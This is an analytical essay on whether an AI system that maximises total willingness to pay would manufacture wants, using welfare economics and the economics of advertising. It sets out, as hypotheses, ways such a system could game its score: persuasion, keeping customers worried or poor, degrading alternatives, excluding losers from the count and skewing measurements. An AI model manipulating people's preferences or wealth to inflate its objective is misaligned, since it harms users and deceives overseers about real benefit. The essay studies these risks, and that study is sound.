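# Would an AI that maximises willingness to pay manufacture wants? Changing preferences, advertising and wealth

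## Willingness to pay and the idea of maximising it

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something, given that person's tastes, wealth and alternatives. Economists add it up across people to judge roads, taxes and safety rules. The total has some appeal as a goal for an artificial intelligence because it is a single number, comes from what people choose, and rises when the system provides things people want. But the system could also raise the total by changing what people want or who has the money, which might be easier than making anything useful.

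If the most Nadia would pay for a second-hand bicycle is £200, that is her willingness to pay. She buys it for £150, and the £50 difference is her consumer surplus. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* describes this surplus as a money measure of the chance to buy at the going price. Once she owns the bicycle, the least she would take to part with it is her willingness to accept, which might be £210.

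The two figures differ because owning the bicycle makes a person slightly richer, and people value things differently when they are richer. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, illustrate the asymmetry with a Ms Smith who owns five bananas and no apples. She can offer at most five bananas for an apple, but she could want any number as compensation for not getting one. The gap becomes enormous for a life-saving operation, because the patient can pay only what they can raise but may not accept any sum to go without it.

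The gap mostly closes when the stakes are small. The economist Steven Landsburg, in *Efficiency* (The Big Questions, 2010), imagines a $10 million guard rail that will certainly save one life among a million people. Each person pays an average of $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of being the one saved, a stake small enough that the two measures nearly agree. If both are about $5, the rail is worth $5 million to people who must pay $10 million for it, so by this measure it isn't worth building.

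### The compensation test

Most changes hurt somebody. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Suppose a town moves its market to another square. Shoppers would together pay £900 for the move, and the stallholders would need £600 to be no worse off. The move passes because the shoppers could pay the stallholders £600 and still be £300 better off, even if they actually pay them nothing.

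Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which gave Britain cheaper bread at the landowners' expense. Kaldor thought that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question on which economists had no special authority. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, was less comfortable with uncompensated losses, and wrote that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". Hicks wanted economists to consider every reform together with a scheme for compensating the losers, but denied that losers should always be compensated.

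In practice, people apply the test by adding up willingness to pay or willingness to accept. Choi, in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, treats that sum as an attempt to implement the test, and notes that the sum and the test can give different results when prices differ between the situations being compared.

The result of the test can also depend on which arrangement is already in place. Suppose one of two flatmates plays the drums. The drummer would pay £30 for permission to play and would want £40 to stop. The other would pay £20 for quiet and would want £50 to put up with the noise. If the flat starts out quiet, allowing the drums fails the test, because the £30 the drummer would pay is less than the £50 the other flatmate would want. If the drums are already allowed, stopping them also fails, because the £20 the other flatmate would pay is less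 than the £40 the drummer would want.

The economist Tibor Scitovsky found the opposite problem in 1941, a case where the test approves a change and then, once the change has happened, approves reversing it. Feldman lists conditions under which these contradictions disappear. The most useful is that relative prices stay the same, which cost–benefit studies normally assume. That seems reasonable for one guard rail, but it is a much stronger assumption for a system that supplies a large part of what people buy.

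### Why economists add up money anyway

Nineteenth-century utilitarians hoped to measure happiness and add it up. Feldman points out that nobody knows how to test whether one situation is five times as good for Eve as another, or how to put Adam's happiness and Eve's on a common scale. Hicks compared the problem to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers, all working on different principles, because each person has a scale of preferences and nothing shows how one person's scale lines up with another's. Amounts of money can be compared and added without such a test, since two pounds is twice one pound whoever holds it.

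Adding up willingness to pay also bases value on people's own choices. The economist David Friedman considers this both a strength and a fault of the method, which goes back to Alfred Marshall. The method measures value by what people do, so no official has to decide what is good for them, but it also makes no essential distinction between the value of insulin and the value of heroin. Friedman accepts that defining value by action may give wrong answers. But the alternative is to find someone who knows a person's interests better than that person does and can be trusted to pursue them, and he doubts that this is easy.

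The Kaldor–Hicks test implicitly compares people, despite the claim that it avoids doing so. Hendren (2020) points out that the test is mathematically equivalent to giving everyone's pound the same weight at every level of income. This weighting is not neutral between people, because willingness to pay depends on wealth.

A developer might still use such a sum because training an AI system usually requires a score, and "do what is good for people" does not supply one. Willingness to pay measures bicycles, medical advice and quiet evenings in one unit. The sum subtracts costs in that unit, so wasting resources lowers the system's score. The developer also does not have to write down a theory of the good life, which users would dispute and the developer would probably get wrong.

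### Taking wants as they are

In *Efficient Isn't Moral*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson gives perhaps the clearest defence of efficiency as something other than a moral theory. He argues that efficiency analysis is a tool for finding deals that tend to get everyone more of what they want, and that it is badly suited to choosing moral acts except where morality coincides with giving people what they want. He thinks the analysis should count every want, including the racist's, because people offended by racism have wants too, and if they are offended enough, racists won't get much of what they want.

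Hanson (2009), in *Efficient economist's pledge*, turned this into a code of conduct. The economist Bryan Caplan, a frequent opponent of Hanson's, quotes its central passage in *The Pledge for Efficiency versus the Attack on Signaling* (Bet On It). The economist promises to suggest deals that would get clients more of what they want, to take no hidden benefits, and not to preach: "I accept my client's wants as they are". With "assistant" in place of "economist", the pledge would read like a design brief for a commercial AI system.

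Hanson holds that losses and gains tend to cancel over many decisions, so a consistent policy of efficiency leaves everyone better off, or at least lets everyone expect to be. Caplan replies in Econlib (2009) that "everyone" means billions of people, some of whom have unusual tastes and already like things the way they are. In Econlib (2010), he adds that efficiency helps people who want the efficient outcome but also hurts people who do not. Caplan is surely right that the policy would not leave literally everyone better off. Hanson also argues that a reputation for neutrality makes economists persuasive, and Caplan asks for evidence of this in Econlib (2009).

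Hanson's pledge, though, covers deals that help clients *if accepted*, so a client who would lose can refuse. A system that maximises total willingness to pay doesn't need anyone's acceptance. It can improve its score by imposing a £600 loss on the stallholders to get £900 for the shoppers. The defence of efficiency as an aid to bargaining therefore doesn't automatically justify efficiency as a goal that a system pursues by itself.

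Caplan's strongest objection is to a different clause of the pledge, which tells the adviser to infer wants mostly from actions when actions and words conflict. Caplan thinks this leaves the adviser almost unlimited room for interpretation, since the louder clients insist that they want to spend on health care, the more the adviser may conclude that they secretly want help spending less. An AI system that estimates willingness to pay from behaviour has the same room for interpretation, and it may also be able to influence that behaviour.

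### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Tyler Cowen, another economist, objects that people are often ill-informed, confused or inconsistent, so satisfying their preferences cannot be all that matters. Hanson answers in Overcoming Bias' *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences* that people rarely say this about their own preferences. When they bargain with others over what to do, they want the analysis to reflect what they actually prefer, not the analyst's priorities. This is a convincing account of what people will accept from an adviser, but it does not show that getting what they prefer makes them better off.

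Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that satisfying people's preferences must make them better off. People pay for things that have nothing to do with their own interests, such as famine relief in a country they will never visit. They also pay because of false beliefs. Someone may be willing to pay £30 for a useless remedy and get no benefit from it. So welfare is not preference satisfaction, and an economics that equated the two would rest on a mistake.

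Hausman and McPherson nevertheless defend cost–benefit analysis because they think preferences can serve as *evidence* of welfare. The evidence is reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. An economist can then use willingness to pay without settling what well-being is. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that this does not yet fully solve the problem. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues for the rival view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences.

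On the evidential view, it matters how a preference came about, which is awkward for a system that tries to maximise total willingness to pay. If the system spreads a false belief about the remedy and willingness to pay climbs to £80, the score rises, but the increase is not evidence that the remedy does the buyer more good. A change of taste that involves no false belief is a harder case. The buyer may be self-interested and a good judge by the standards of the new taste, and then Hausman and McPherson's conditions do not obviously rule the preference out.

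### The willingness-to-pay maximiser

A *willingness-to-pay maximiser* is a system whose score is the sum of people's willingness to pay for what it brings about, less its costs. For an outcome $x$,

$$S(x) = \sum_i w_i(x) - c(x),$$

where $w_i(x)$ is the willingness to pay of person $i$ and $c(x)$ is the cost of bringing $x$ about.

Such a system differs from a profit maximiser. Suppose a service costs £10 per person to supply, and three people would pay £50, £35 and £15 for it. The willingness-to-pay maximiser serves all three, for a score of £100 − £30 = £70. A firm that must charge everyone the same price makes the most profit, £50, by charging £35 and selling to two people. The third person goes without, despite being willing to pay more than the service costs. If the firm could charge each customer the most they would pay, it would serve all three, as the maximiser does, and make £70.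 The only difference would be who ends up with the money. Most firms capture only part of what their customers would pay, so evidence about how firms behave is an imperfect guide to the maximiser.

A willingness-to-pay maximiser also differs from a system that maximises preference satisfaction. If two patients want the last dose of a medicine and one would pay £200 and the other £20, the willingness-to-pay maximiser gives it to the first. A preference satisfier would give it to whoever wants it more, which the bids alone don't establish. The two systems can also favour opposite changes to people's wants. Suppose a preference satisfier's score is the share of people's wants that they manage to fulfil. It could do well by leaving people with few wants, all of them met. A willingness-to-pay maximiser gains nothing from people who want nothing from it, so it does better when they want more, and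 want it badly enough to pay.

### What the sum holds fixed

All of these tests treat tastes and wealth as fixed during the calculation. Hicks assumes that each individual has "a certain scale of preferences", and defines the best organisation of an economy for given resources and scales. This was reasonable for the questions Hicks had in mind, since repealing a tariff on grain, for example, makes bread cheaper but has little effect on whether people like it.

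The assumption fails when preferences are *endogenous*, meaning that they are partly produced by the system or policy they are used to judge. This need not be sinister. Economic models generally assume that people value a thing the same whether or not they own it, but Hoffman and Spitzer report in *Willingness to Pay vs. Willingness to Accept* that researchers in economics and law have begun to doubt this. If those doubts are justified, giving Nadia the bicycle could change what it is worth to her, beyond the small effect of making her richer. Her preferences before and after the change could then give different valuations, and Hicks's framework offers no way to choose between the two sets of preferences.

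This raises three suspicions about a willingness-to-pay maximiser. The first is that it would manufacture wants. A campaign that makes cycling look enviable might raise Nadia's £200 to £260 without changing the bicycle. The second is that it would move wealth towards big spenders. If it shifted £1,000 to Nadia from a neighbour who cares little for anything the system provides, total willingness to pay can rise even though nobody's tastes have changed. The third is that it would shape tastes slowly, with a cheap first bicycle, then a club, then a year of habit. By the end Nadia would pay £600 for her next bicycle and would say, if asked, that she was glad of the change.

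## Ways the score can rise when tastes and wealth can change

Each suspicion about the willingness-to-pay maximiser involves something that the usual calculation holds fixed, so it helps to write down where one person's figure comes from. Let $w$ be the money Nadia has to spend, and let her *outside option* be whatever she has if she doesn't get the bicycle, perhaps the bus. The most she would pay is the $v$ that leaves her exactly as well off as going without:

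$$u(\text{good},\, w - v;\, \text{taste}) = u(\text{outside option},\, w;\, \text{taste}).$$

Here $u$ measures how well off she is by her own tastes. *Hicksian Welfare Measures and the Normative Endowment Effect* (Weber, 2010) uses the same equation for almost any change in a person's circumstances, including changes in prices or in what is for sale.

For a small extra amount of a good, the equation reduces to a ratio:

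$$\text{marginal willingness to pay} = \frac{\text{marginal value of the good}}{\text{marginal value of money}}.$$

*Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem, and the Lack of a Unique Objectively Efficient Allocation* (Lozada, 2020) derives this ratio for a shopper buying cheese from a seller who charges the highest price the shopper would pay for each extra sliver.

Some numbers make the general equation easier to use. Suppose Nadia's wellbeing is her remaining money multiplied by $A = 105$ if she has the bicycle, and by $B = 100$ if she takes the bus. Setting $A(w - v) = Bw$ gives

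$$v = w\left(1 - \frac{B}{A}\right).$$

With £4,200 to spend, Nadia would pay £200 for the bicycle. If someone gave it to her, she would want $w(A/B - 1)$, or £210, to part with it. Weber proves that a person's willingness to accept always equals what they would pay if they were richer by that amount, so with £4,410, Nadia would pay £210.

### The levers

The most obvious way to raise $v$ is to make Nadia want the bicycle more. If $A$ goes from 105 to 112, she would pay £450. Better brakes could do this, as could accurate information about how easy the bicycle is to repair. An advert that makes cycling look enviable could also do it without improving or explaining the product, which is called *demand creation*. The formula represents all three as the same increase in $A$, so the score rises by £250 whichever one the system uses.

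Weber points out, though, that rescaling a person's utility leaves both measures unchanged. If a system made Nadia twice as enthusiastic about everything, doubling $A$ and $B$ together, she would still pay £200. To raise that amount by changing her tastes, the system has to make her value the bicycle more relative to the alternatives.

A system can also raise $v$ by lowering the bottom half of the ratio, which measures how much money matters to the buyer. If Nadia were given another £1,000, she would pay about £248 for the bicycle, although she likes it no more than before. Lozada remarks that "willingness and ability to pay" would be a more accurate name. Weber shows that the payment cannot fall as income rises if the benefit of the good doesn't shrink with income and each extra pound matters no more than the last. If the benefit does shrink, the payment can fall. For example, a bus pass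 may be worth less to someone who can now afford a car, so a system that sells bus passes could gain by keeping its customers poor.

Easier credit can raise the score in a similar way. If Nadia has £100 in the bank and her salary arrives on Friday, she cannot offer £200 today, however much she wants the bicycle. A loan lets her offer it. Her repayments later reduce what she can pay for other things, but a system that adds up its score over a short period would not count that reduction.

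Money also matters less when there is less worth spending it on. Suppose the local cafés and cinemas get worse, so that Nadia's wellbeing now rises with the square root of her remaining money instead of in proportion to it. She would then pay about £390 for the bicycle, although neither it nor her bank balance has changed.

The system could also damage the outside option. If the bus becomes less frequent and $B$ falls from 100 to 98, Nadia's willingness to pay for the bicycle rises to £280. Whether this raises the system's score depends on how the developer set it up. A *level score* adds up willingness to pay for the goods provided, so it rises by £80. A *change score* adds up people's gains and losses, money included, from a move between two states. Here, Nadia moves from having a good bus and no bicycle to having a poor bus and a bicycle. If she doesn't need the bus once she can cycle,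 that move is still worth £200 to her, so making the bus worse doesn't raise the score.

The sum defined earlier, willingness to pay for what the system brings about, could be read either way. The difference matters a great deal for a system that can affect the alternatives, but it is easy to overlook when they are fixed, as they are for a guard rail.

### Changing the figures or the people who count

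A system can only estimate $v$, and it can raise the estimate without making anyone willing to pay more, for instance by mentioning a high price before asking people what they would pay. Anyone who combines people's values into one total has to decide who has standing, how to measure what each person values, and how to add up the results. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes how each decision can be manipulated, with examples that include giving standing only to allies, asking loaded questions, and gerrymandering.

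Summing willingness to pay is already a contestable way to combine people's preferences. Baum observes that people in a market "vote with dollars", and that the rich may pay a lot for something they don't much care about.

Changing who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses count, can raise the score just as much. If the stallholders in the town market live outside the boundary and the score covers only residents, moving the market gains £900 instead of £300. Excluding people who lose from a change always raises the total. Adding people can raise it too, but only if they bring money. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on welfare economics with advanced AI, discusses the possibility of AI systems that duplicate themselves, which would be alarming if each copy had a vote. Copies that share one budget would add much less to a sum of payments. Ten copies of Nadia with £420 each would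 pay £20 apiece for a bicycle, or £200 altogether, and would need ten bicycles.

Most of the manipulators Baum discusses are people, such as designers, hackers and governments. Baum also considers that an AI system following the values of everyone alive might create an incentive to kill those who disagree. But the paper expressly excludes the use of AI in digital marketing, on the ground that marketing does not try to influence the values an AI system follows. That distinction fails for a willingness-to-pay maximiser, because an advert that raises what Nadia would pay also raises the number the system is trying to maximise. The system can therefore use ordinary marketing to change its own measure of success.

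Baum argues that we can't use the total to decide who should have standing, because the total depends on who has it. The same seems true of measurement. Somebody has to choose the rules for both by some other standard, and then keep the system from changing them.

### Why the score must be in real money

If every price and every income doubles, Nadia would pay £400 for the bicycle instead of £200 and be no better off, but a score in plain pounds would double too. A system that supplies much of what people buy might therefore be able to raise its score by pushing prices up. To prevent this, the developer has to divide the score by a price index, which tracks the cost of a typical collection of goods.

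The right collection depends on what people want. Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, study what happens when tastes change, whether because of ageing, illness, fads or advertising. A standard index weights each price rise by what people were spending at the time. If people have since come to like the products whose prices were rising more than they did then, the index gives those price rises too little weight, judged by current tastes.

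A study of non-durable consumer goods from 2004 to 2019 finds that standard indices understated inflation, measured by current tastes, by around 0.5% between 2018 and 2019 and by 4% over the whole period. This error is small compared with the other ways the score can rise. But if a system persuaded people to want things whose prices were rising, the error would make it look better in "real" terms than it should.

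### Whose tastes should value the result?

Correcting for inflation still leaves the question of how to treat the change in taste itself. Suppose a good costs £1 to make, and people think it worthless at first but would each pay £5 after some persuasion. Is supplying it a gain?

There are at least three ways to answer:

- A *current-taste score* values each state by the tastes people have in that state. Before the persuasion they have nothing, worth £0. Afterwards they have something worth £5 that cost £1, so the score rises by £4.
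- A *final-taste score* values both states by the tastes people end up with. Going without is still worth £0, so this score also rises by £4.
- An *initial-taste score* values both states by the tastes people started with. The good is worth nothing and costs £1, so the score falls by £1.

The current-taste and final-taste scores agree here only because the good replaces nothing. Suppose people used to swim in a lake for free, and each valued it at £3. The persuasion works partly by making the lake seem shabby, so they stop swimming and come to value it at £0.

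| Score | Good replaces nothing | Good replaces the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Current-taste | +£4 | +£1 |
| Final-taste | +£4 | +£4 |
| Initial-taste | −£1 | −£4 |

The current-taste score still counts the £3 that swimming was worth when people enjoyed it, but the final-taste score doesn't. Disparaging what people already have therefore doesn't lower the final-taste score.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find the same difference in a model of AI systems that can influence their users. They call the three standards real-time, final and initial reward. In one example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self rates the influence at −100, but once converted he rates each further act of influence at +100. Real-time reward includes the initial −100, so influencing Bob raises the total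 reward only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Under final reward, influencing him raises the total even if the system plans only one step ahead, because the converted Bob's preferences are also used to rate the conversion itself.

The initial-taste score would also reject a music course for someone who cannot yet hear what is good about string quartets. The figures £0, £5 and £1 don't distinguish the course from a con. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that the influence on Bob can seem desirable under a different story with exactly the same mathematical structure. Choosing among the scores therefore requires a judgement, beyond the payments themselves, about which changes of taste should count.

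Economists who measure the cost of living have also disagreed about how to treat changes in taste. As Baqaee and Burstein describe it, Redding and Weinstein (2020) treat a change in taste as equivalent to a change in price, so coming to like a product more is equivalent to finding it cheaper. This is close to the current-taste score. Baqaee and Burstein instead hold tastes fixed, usually at their final values, and ask how much extra income would have made the old set of options as good as the new one. They refuse to compare a person's satisfaction before and after the taste change.

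Baqaee and Burstein's measure compares what people *could* have, so it is stricter than a final-taste score that compares what they actually have. If the £5 good was already in the shops for £1, persuasion adds no option that people lacked, and the measure gives a gain of zero. That seems right for a pure change of mind, and it suggests that a final-taste standard needn't reward all demand creation. But if the good is new, the measure gives a gain of £4, so it would still reward a system that invented a worthless product and then taught people to want it.

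### Can people pay more than they own?

Because people have limited money, manufacturing wants may soon stop raising the score. If Nadia has £4,200, no amount of persuasion can make her pay £5,000 for a bicycle.

The objection is correct for a single all-or-nothing payment. In Lozada's example, a shopper with $2 has spent $1 on a quarter of a pound of cheese. As the seller offers more cheese, the most the shopper would pay for all of it approaches the remaining $1 but never exceeds it. The shopper would pay up to $0.75 to have one pound in total.

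But a careless estimate can exceed the limit. A common shortcut is to measure the area under the ordinary demand curve, which shows how much people buy at each price. In Lozada's example, this values the same extra cheese at about $1.39, more than the shopper has left. This leaves out the effect of paying for some of the cheese, which makes the shopper poorer and less willing to pay for the rest. Alfred Marshall knew about this problem but thought it negligible for something like tea, which takes up a small part of anyone's budget. That reasoning would not apply to a system that supplied half of what a household buys.

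The limit also fails when the system asks about one good at a time. Suppose it offers Nadia thirty products, each of which would multiply her wellbeing by 1.05, as the bicycle does. She would pay £200 for any one of them alone, so the thirty separate answers add up to £6,000. But she would pay only about £3,228 for the whole package, because each purchase leaves her with less money for the next. After paying £200 for the first product, she would have £4,000 left and would pay only about £190 for the second.

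Hoehn and Randall (1985), in *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs*, prove a general version of this for government agencies that evaluate regulations separately. With enough programmes, the sum of the separate values must overstate the value of the whole set, assuming it is always possible to find another programme whose net benefit, valued by itself, exceeds some fixed minimum. If that minimum is £100 and everyone's resources total £1 million, the separate values must add up to more than £1 million once there are more than 10,000 programmes, even though people could never pay that much for the whole set. With only a few programmes, the sum can instead be too low, because some goods are worth more together, like a bicycle and a cycle path.

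They propose valuing the programmes in sequence, assuming each time that people have already paid for the earlier ones. For Nadia's thirty products, this gives £3,228 again. Without that rule, a maximiser could score more by selling thirty small products than by offering the same benefits as one package. Charging low prices wouldn't expose the mistake, because Nadia would never run out of money.

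Willingness to accept, as with the life-saving operation, has no such limit even for one good. If Lozada's shopper, whose whole income was $2, had to give up nine-tenths of the quarter-pound, she would require $9 in compensation. As the amount left approaches zero, the required sum grows without bound. Wealth therefore doesn't cap a score that credits the system with what people would demand to give up its products. The score would rise most for products that people had come to feel they couldn't live without.

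Finally, most systems would cover only part of the economy. A system whose score includes only bicycles can gain when Nadia moves money from food or holidays to bicycles. Her £4,200 is still an upper limit, but it is twenty-one times what she now offers, so there is plenty of room for persuasion. If the score covered everything she buys, the system would no longer gain by moving her money from one shop to another. It could still raise the score in the other ways, and her total wealth would matter more.

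### Wants that are easy to satisfy and wants that pay

The best-known worry about AI and changing preferences is rather different. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns against giving AI systems an incentive to change people's preferences "in order to make them easier to satisfy". He also argues that content algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable.

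A willingness-to-pay maximiser with a level score would often score higher if people were harder to satisfy, as long as its products could relieve their dissatisfaction and they had money to spend. If Nadia learned to enjoy the bus, raising $B$ from 100 to 104, her willingness to pay for the bicycle would drop from £200 to £40. This would make a preference satisfier's job easier but lower this system's score by £160.

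An example from Carroll and colleagues shows how different the two incentives can be. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Because its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, the assistant learns to soothe her worries about her health and then to support her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. If the assistant were instead scored on her willingness to pay for its diet plans, soothing her would destroy the demand for them. It would do better to keep her worried and make her believe that the next plan will help.

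The preference satisfier and the maximiser both benefit when wants are easy to meet and people are predictable. The maximiser's score subtracts costs, so it gains more from a want that is cheap to supply than from an equally strong one that is expensive to supply, and it gains nothing from a craving for something impossible. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes systems that become good at satisfying wants they help to "induce, intensify, or narrow". Narrowing suits the preference satisfier, while the maximiser does best with wants that are intense, cheap to meet and backed by money.

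*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want. Willingness to pay has the same problem. Russell's warning signs are also less useful when a system maximises willingness to pay, because the people it influences needn't look placid or easily pleased and might look like enthusiastic customers who keep asking for more.

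## Advertising in economic theory: when a created want counts as a gain

Economists were arguing about manufactured wants, mostly in advertising, long before anyone proposed scoring an AI system. *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1958), imagines a man attacked every morning by demons that fill him with a passion for silk shirts one day and for chamber pots or orange squash the next. Anyone who found him these goods, however odd, would deserve applause. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and feeding them only stirred them up, he might wonder whether having fewer demons would help him more than having more goods.

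Galbraith thought rich societies were in this man's position. One household's purchases make the neighbours want the same things, and firms spend heavily on advertising to create desires that their products then satisfy. "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants," he wrote. He called this the Dependence Effect.

His formal conclusion is more modest than his talk of demons. He says only that economists can no longer assume people are better off when production is higher, because wants may have risen along with it. He also argues that a want can't be urgent if an advertiser had to create it, since nobody needs to tell a hungry man to eat. This second argument is weaker, because doctors often have to tell people with high blood pressure that they need treatment, and the need is still urgent.

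Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that people learn nearly all their wants from others, and counted only food, shelter and sex as innate. But he said that Galbraith's reasoning would make literature worthless too. Nobody wanted Jane Austen's novels before there were novels, and schools deliberately try to give children a taste for books. Poetry is no less valuable to a pupil who likes it only because a teacher taught them to.

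Hayek is surely right that the origin of a want doesn't settle what it is worth. But he conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, and this concession matters a good deal for an AI that maximises willingness to pay. He denied that any producer has this power, because each one competes with many others and because people influence one another far more than any seller influences them.

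Hayek's argument is a defence of markets in which many sellers push buyers towards different products. A single system that supplied much of what people buy and advised them on what to buy would be closer to the case he conceded. It could gain a lot by making millions of people want its products slightly more, without completely determining anyone's wants.

### Judging a campaign by one set of tastes

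Neither man offered a way to calculate whether a particular campaign does good. The economist Braithwaite had already tried in 1928, in a paper that Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, calls perceptive but largely forgotten. Braithwaite valued everything by the tastes people had before the campaign (the initial-taste score). She found that a campaign that only shifts tastes can benefit buyers only if the price falls, which might happen if higher sales let the firm produce more cheaply.

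Even when advertising lowers the price, buyers may end up worse off by their original tastes. Suppose a town buys 100 tins of soup a week at £2. After a campaign the price drops to £1.90 and people buy 170 tins, although by their original tastes they would have bought only 110 at that price. If the demand curves are straight lines, buyers gain £10.50 from the lower price on those 110 tins. They lose £18 on the other 60, which by their original tastes are worth an average of 30p less than they cost. If the price had dropped to £1.80 and the campaign had still added 60 tins, the gain would have been £22 and the loss still £18, leaving buyers £4 better off.

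Braithwaite's calculation covers only the buyers. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, added the firm's profit. They also accepted either the old tastes or the new ones, provided they used the same tastes to value the situation before and after the campaign. This permits an initial-taste score or a final-taste score, but not a current-taste score.

A small campaign for mugs illustrates their argument. A firm sells 1,000 mugs at £5, and each costs £3 to make. It then spends £40 on adverts, which let it sell 1,010 mugs at £5.05.

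1. The firm's profit before advertising costs rises from £2,000 to £2,070.50. After paying for the adverts, it is £30.50 better off.
2. £50 of the extra revenue comes from the 1,000 mugs it was already selling, because each now costs 5p more. The firm gains this £50 and the buyers lose it.
3. The ten extra mugs are worth about £5 each to the people who buy them and cost £3 to make, which is a gain of about £20.
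4. The campaign therefore produces about £20 of value and costs £40, so society loses about £20 even though the firm profits.

In general, for a small campaign,

$$\Delta W \approx \Delta \Pi - Q_0\,\Delta P,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in total welfare, $\Delta \Pi$ is the change in profit after paying for the campaign, $Q_0$ is the quantity sold beforehand and $\Delta P$ is the price rise. For the mugs, this gives £30.50 − £50 = −£19.50.

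The choice between old and new tastes hardly matters here because there are only ten extra mugs, and the two valuations of each mug are close. Each is worth slightly less than £5 by the old tastes and slightly more than £5.05 by the new ones. As the campaign gets smaller, both the number of extra mugs and the gap between the valuations of each one shrink, so the total gap shrinks much faster than the other terms.

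A firm that maximises profit keeps advertising until a little more would add nothing to its profit. At that point $\Delta \Pi$ is zero, so if the last adverts raised the price, the formula gives a loss of $Q_0\,\Delta P$. A monopolist therefore advertises too much, judged by either set of tastes. Dixit and Norman found that the case against advertising was stronger with a few large firms than with one, and stronger still with many competing brands.

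Surprisingly, the campaign still isn't justified when judged by the new tastes, even though people now like the mugs more. By those tastes, the 1,000 mugs people bought before the campaign were already worth more than anyone realised, so the campaign gets no credit for making people like those mugs more when they would have had them anyway.

The argument depends on advertising raising the price. Bagwell finds mixed evidence that it does so in markets with several firms, and some adverts lower prices by helping people find cheaper sellers.

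### One campaign, three totals

Bagwell also sets out a simple model in which the scores differ much more. In a version with convenient numbers, the most that each of 100 people would pay for a product ranges evenly from nothing to £1. Nobody wants more than one, and the product costs nothing to make. At a price $P$ the firm sells $100(1-P)$ units, so it earns the most by charging £0.50 and selling 50.

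A campaign then multiplies what everyone would pay by 1.5. The firm's best price rises to £0.75, and the same 50 people buy.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | £0.50 | £0.75 | +£0.25 |
| Units sold | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Firm's revenue | £25 | £37.50 | +£12.50 |
| Current-taste total | £37.50 | £56.25 | +£18.75 |
| Initial-taste total | £37.50 | £37.50 | 0 |
| Final-taste total | £56.25 | £56.25 | 0 |

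The totals add the buyers' surplus to the firm's revenue, and all the figures leave out the cost of the campaign. Both fixed-taste totals stay the same because the same people have the same products as before. Dixit and Norman's formula gives this result too, since the firm's £12.50 gain is the extra 25p from each of the 50 buyers. By their original tastes, those buyers now spend £37.50 on products worth £37.50 to them, so their earlier £12.50 of surplus has gone to the firm.

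The campaign raises the firm's revenue by £12.50 and the current-taste total by £18.75. If it costs £15, a monopolist will not run it, but a system that maximises the current-taste total will. A system using either fixed standard would not run it, however little it cost.

The monopolist gains less because it charges everyone the same price. The least keen of the 50 buyers would have paid 50p and will now pay 75p, so the firm can raise its price by only 25p without losing sales. The keenest buyer would now pay 50p more than before, but the firm collects only 25p of that. The current-taste total also includes the uncollected amount, which falls from 25p for the keenest buyer to nothing for the least keen and averages 12.5p across the 50.

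A maximiser that can choose the campaign's strength will also choose a stronger campaign than the monopolist would. Suppose the cost of persuasion rises with the square of its strength, so that raising everyone's willingness to pay by 50% costs £6.25 and doubling it costs £25. The monopolist's profit is highest with the 50% campaign. If a system kept the monopolist's pricing but maximised the current-taste total, it would choose a 75% increase, which costs about £14.

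But a willingness-to-pay maximiser wouldn't keep the monopolist's pricing. Because the product costs nothing to make, the maximiser would supply all 100 people and count the increase in each person's willingness to pay as a gain. Its best choice is to double everyone's willingness to pay. That means spending four times as much on persuasion as the monopolist, even though it could have supplied the same 100 people without a campaign.

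Persuasion can also change the fixed-taste totals, by changing who buys. Suppose each unit costs 60p to make and the system sells at cost. Before the campaign 40 people buy, and afterwards 60 do. By the original tastes, the 20 new buyers get products worth less than they cost to make, a total loss of £2. By the new tastes, the same 20 purchases produce a gain of £3, because those buyers are now glad to pay 60p. The current-taste total rises by £19, and the other £16 comes from the 40 people who were already buying.

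A maximiser does not always gain more than a firm, though. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and Ada would pay £10 for it and Ben £6. The firm charges £6 and earns £12. If a campaign raises what Ben would pay to £10 and doesn't affect Ada, the firm can charge both £10 and earn £20. It gains £8, but total willingness to pay rises by only £4.

Bagwell's analysis explains the difference. A monopolist advertises too little by the current-taste standard if advertising raises the product's value most for people who are already keen and extra advertising doesn't reduce the quantity sold. Ben's case is the opposite, because the campaign affects the buyer whose reluctance was holding the price down. So whether a maximiser would persuade people more than a firm does depends partly on whom persuasion affects. The maximiser has the stronger incentive if adverts mainly make keen buyers keener.

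### Could the extra value be real?

Dixit and Norman knowingly left out the increased value of products that people were already buying. Fisher and McGowan (1979) objected to this in *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on the original article. As Bagwell reports their point, buyers may really get more from an advertised product, for example because it brings them social prestige. A watch that everyone recognises may give its owner more pleasure than an identical watch that nobody has heard of.

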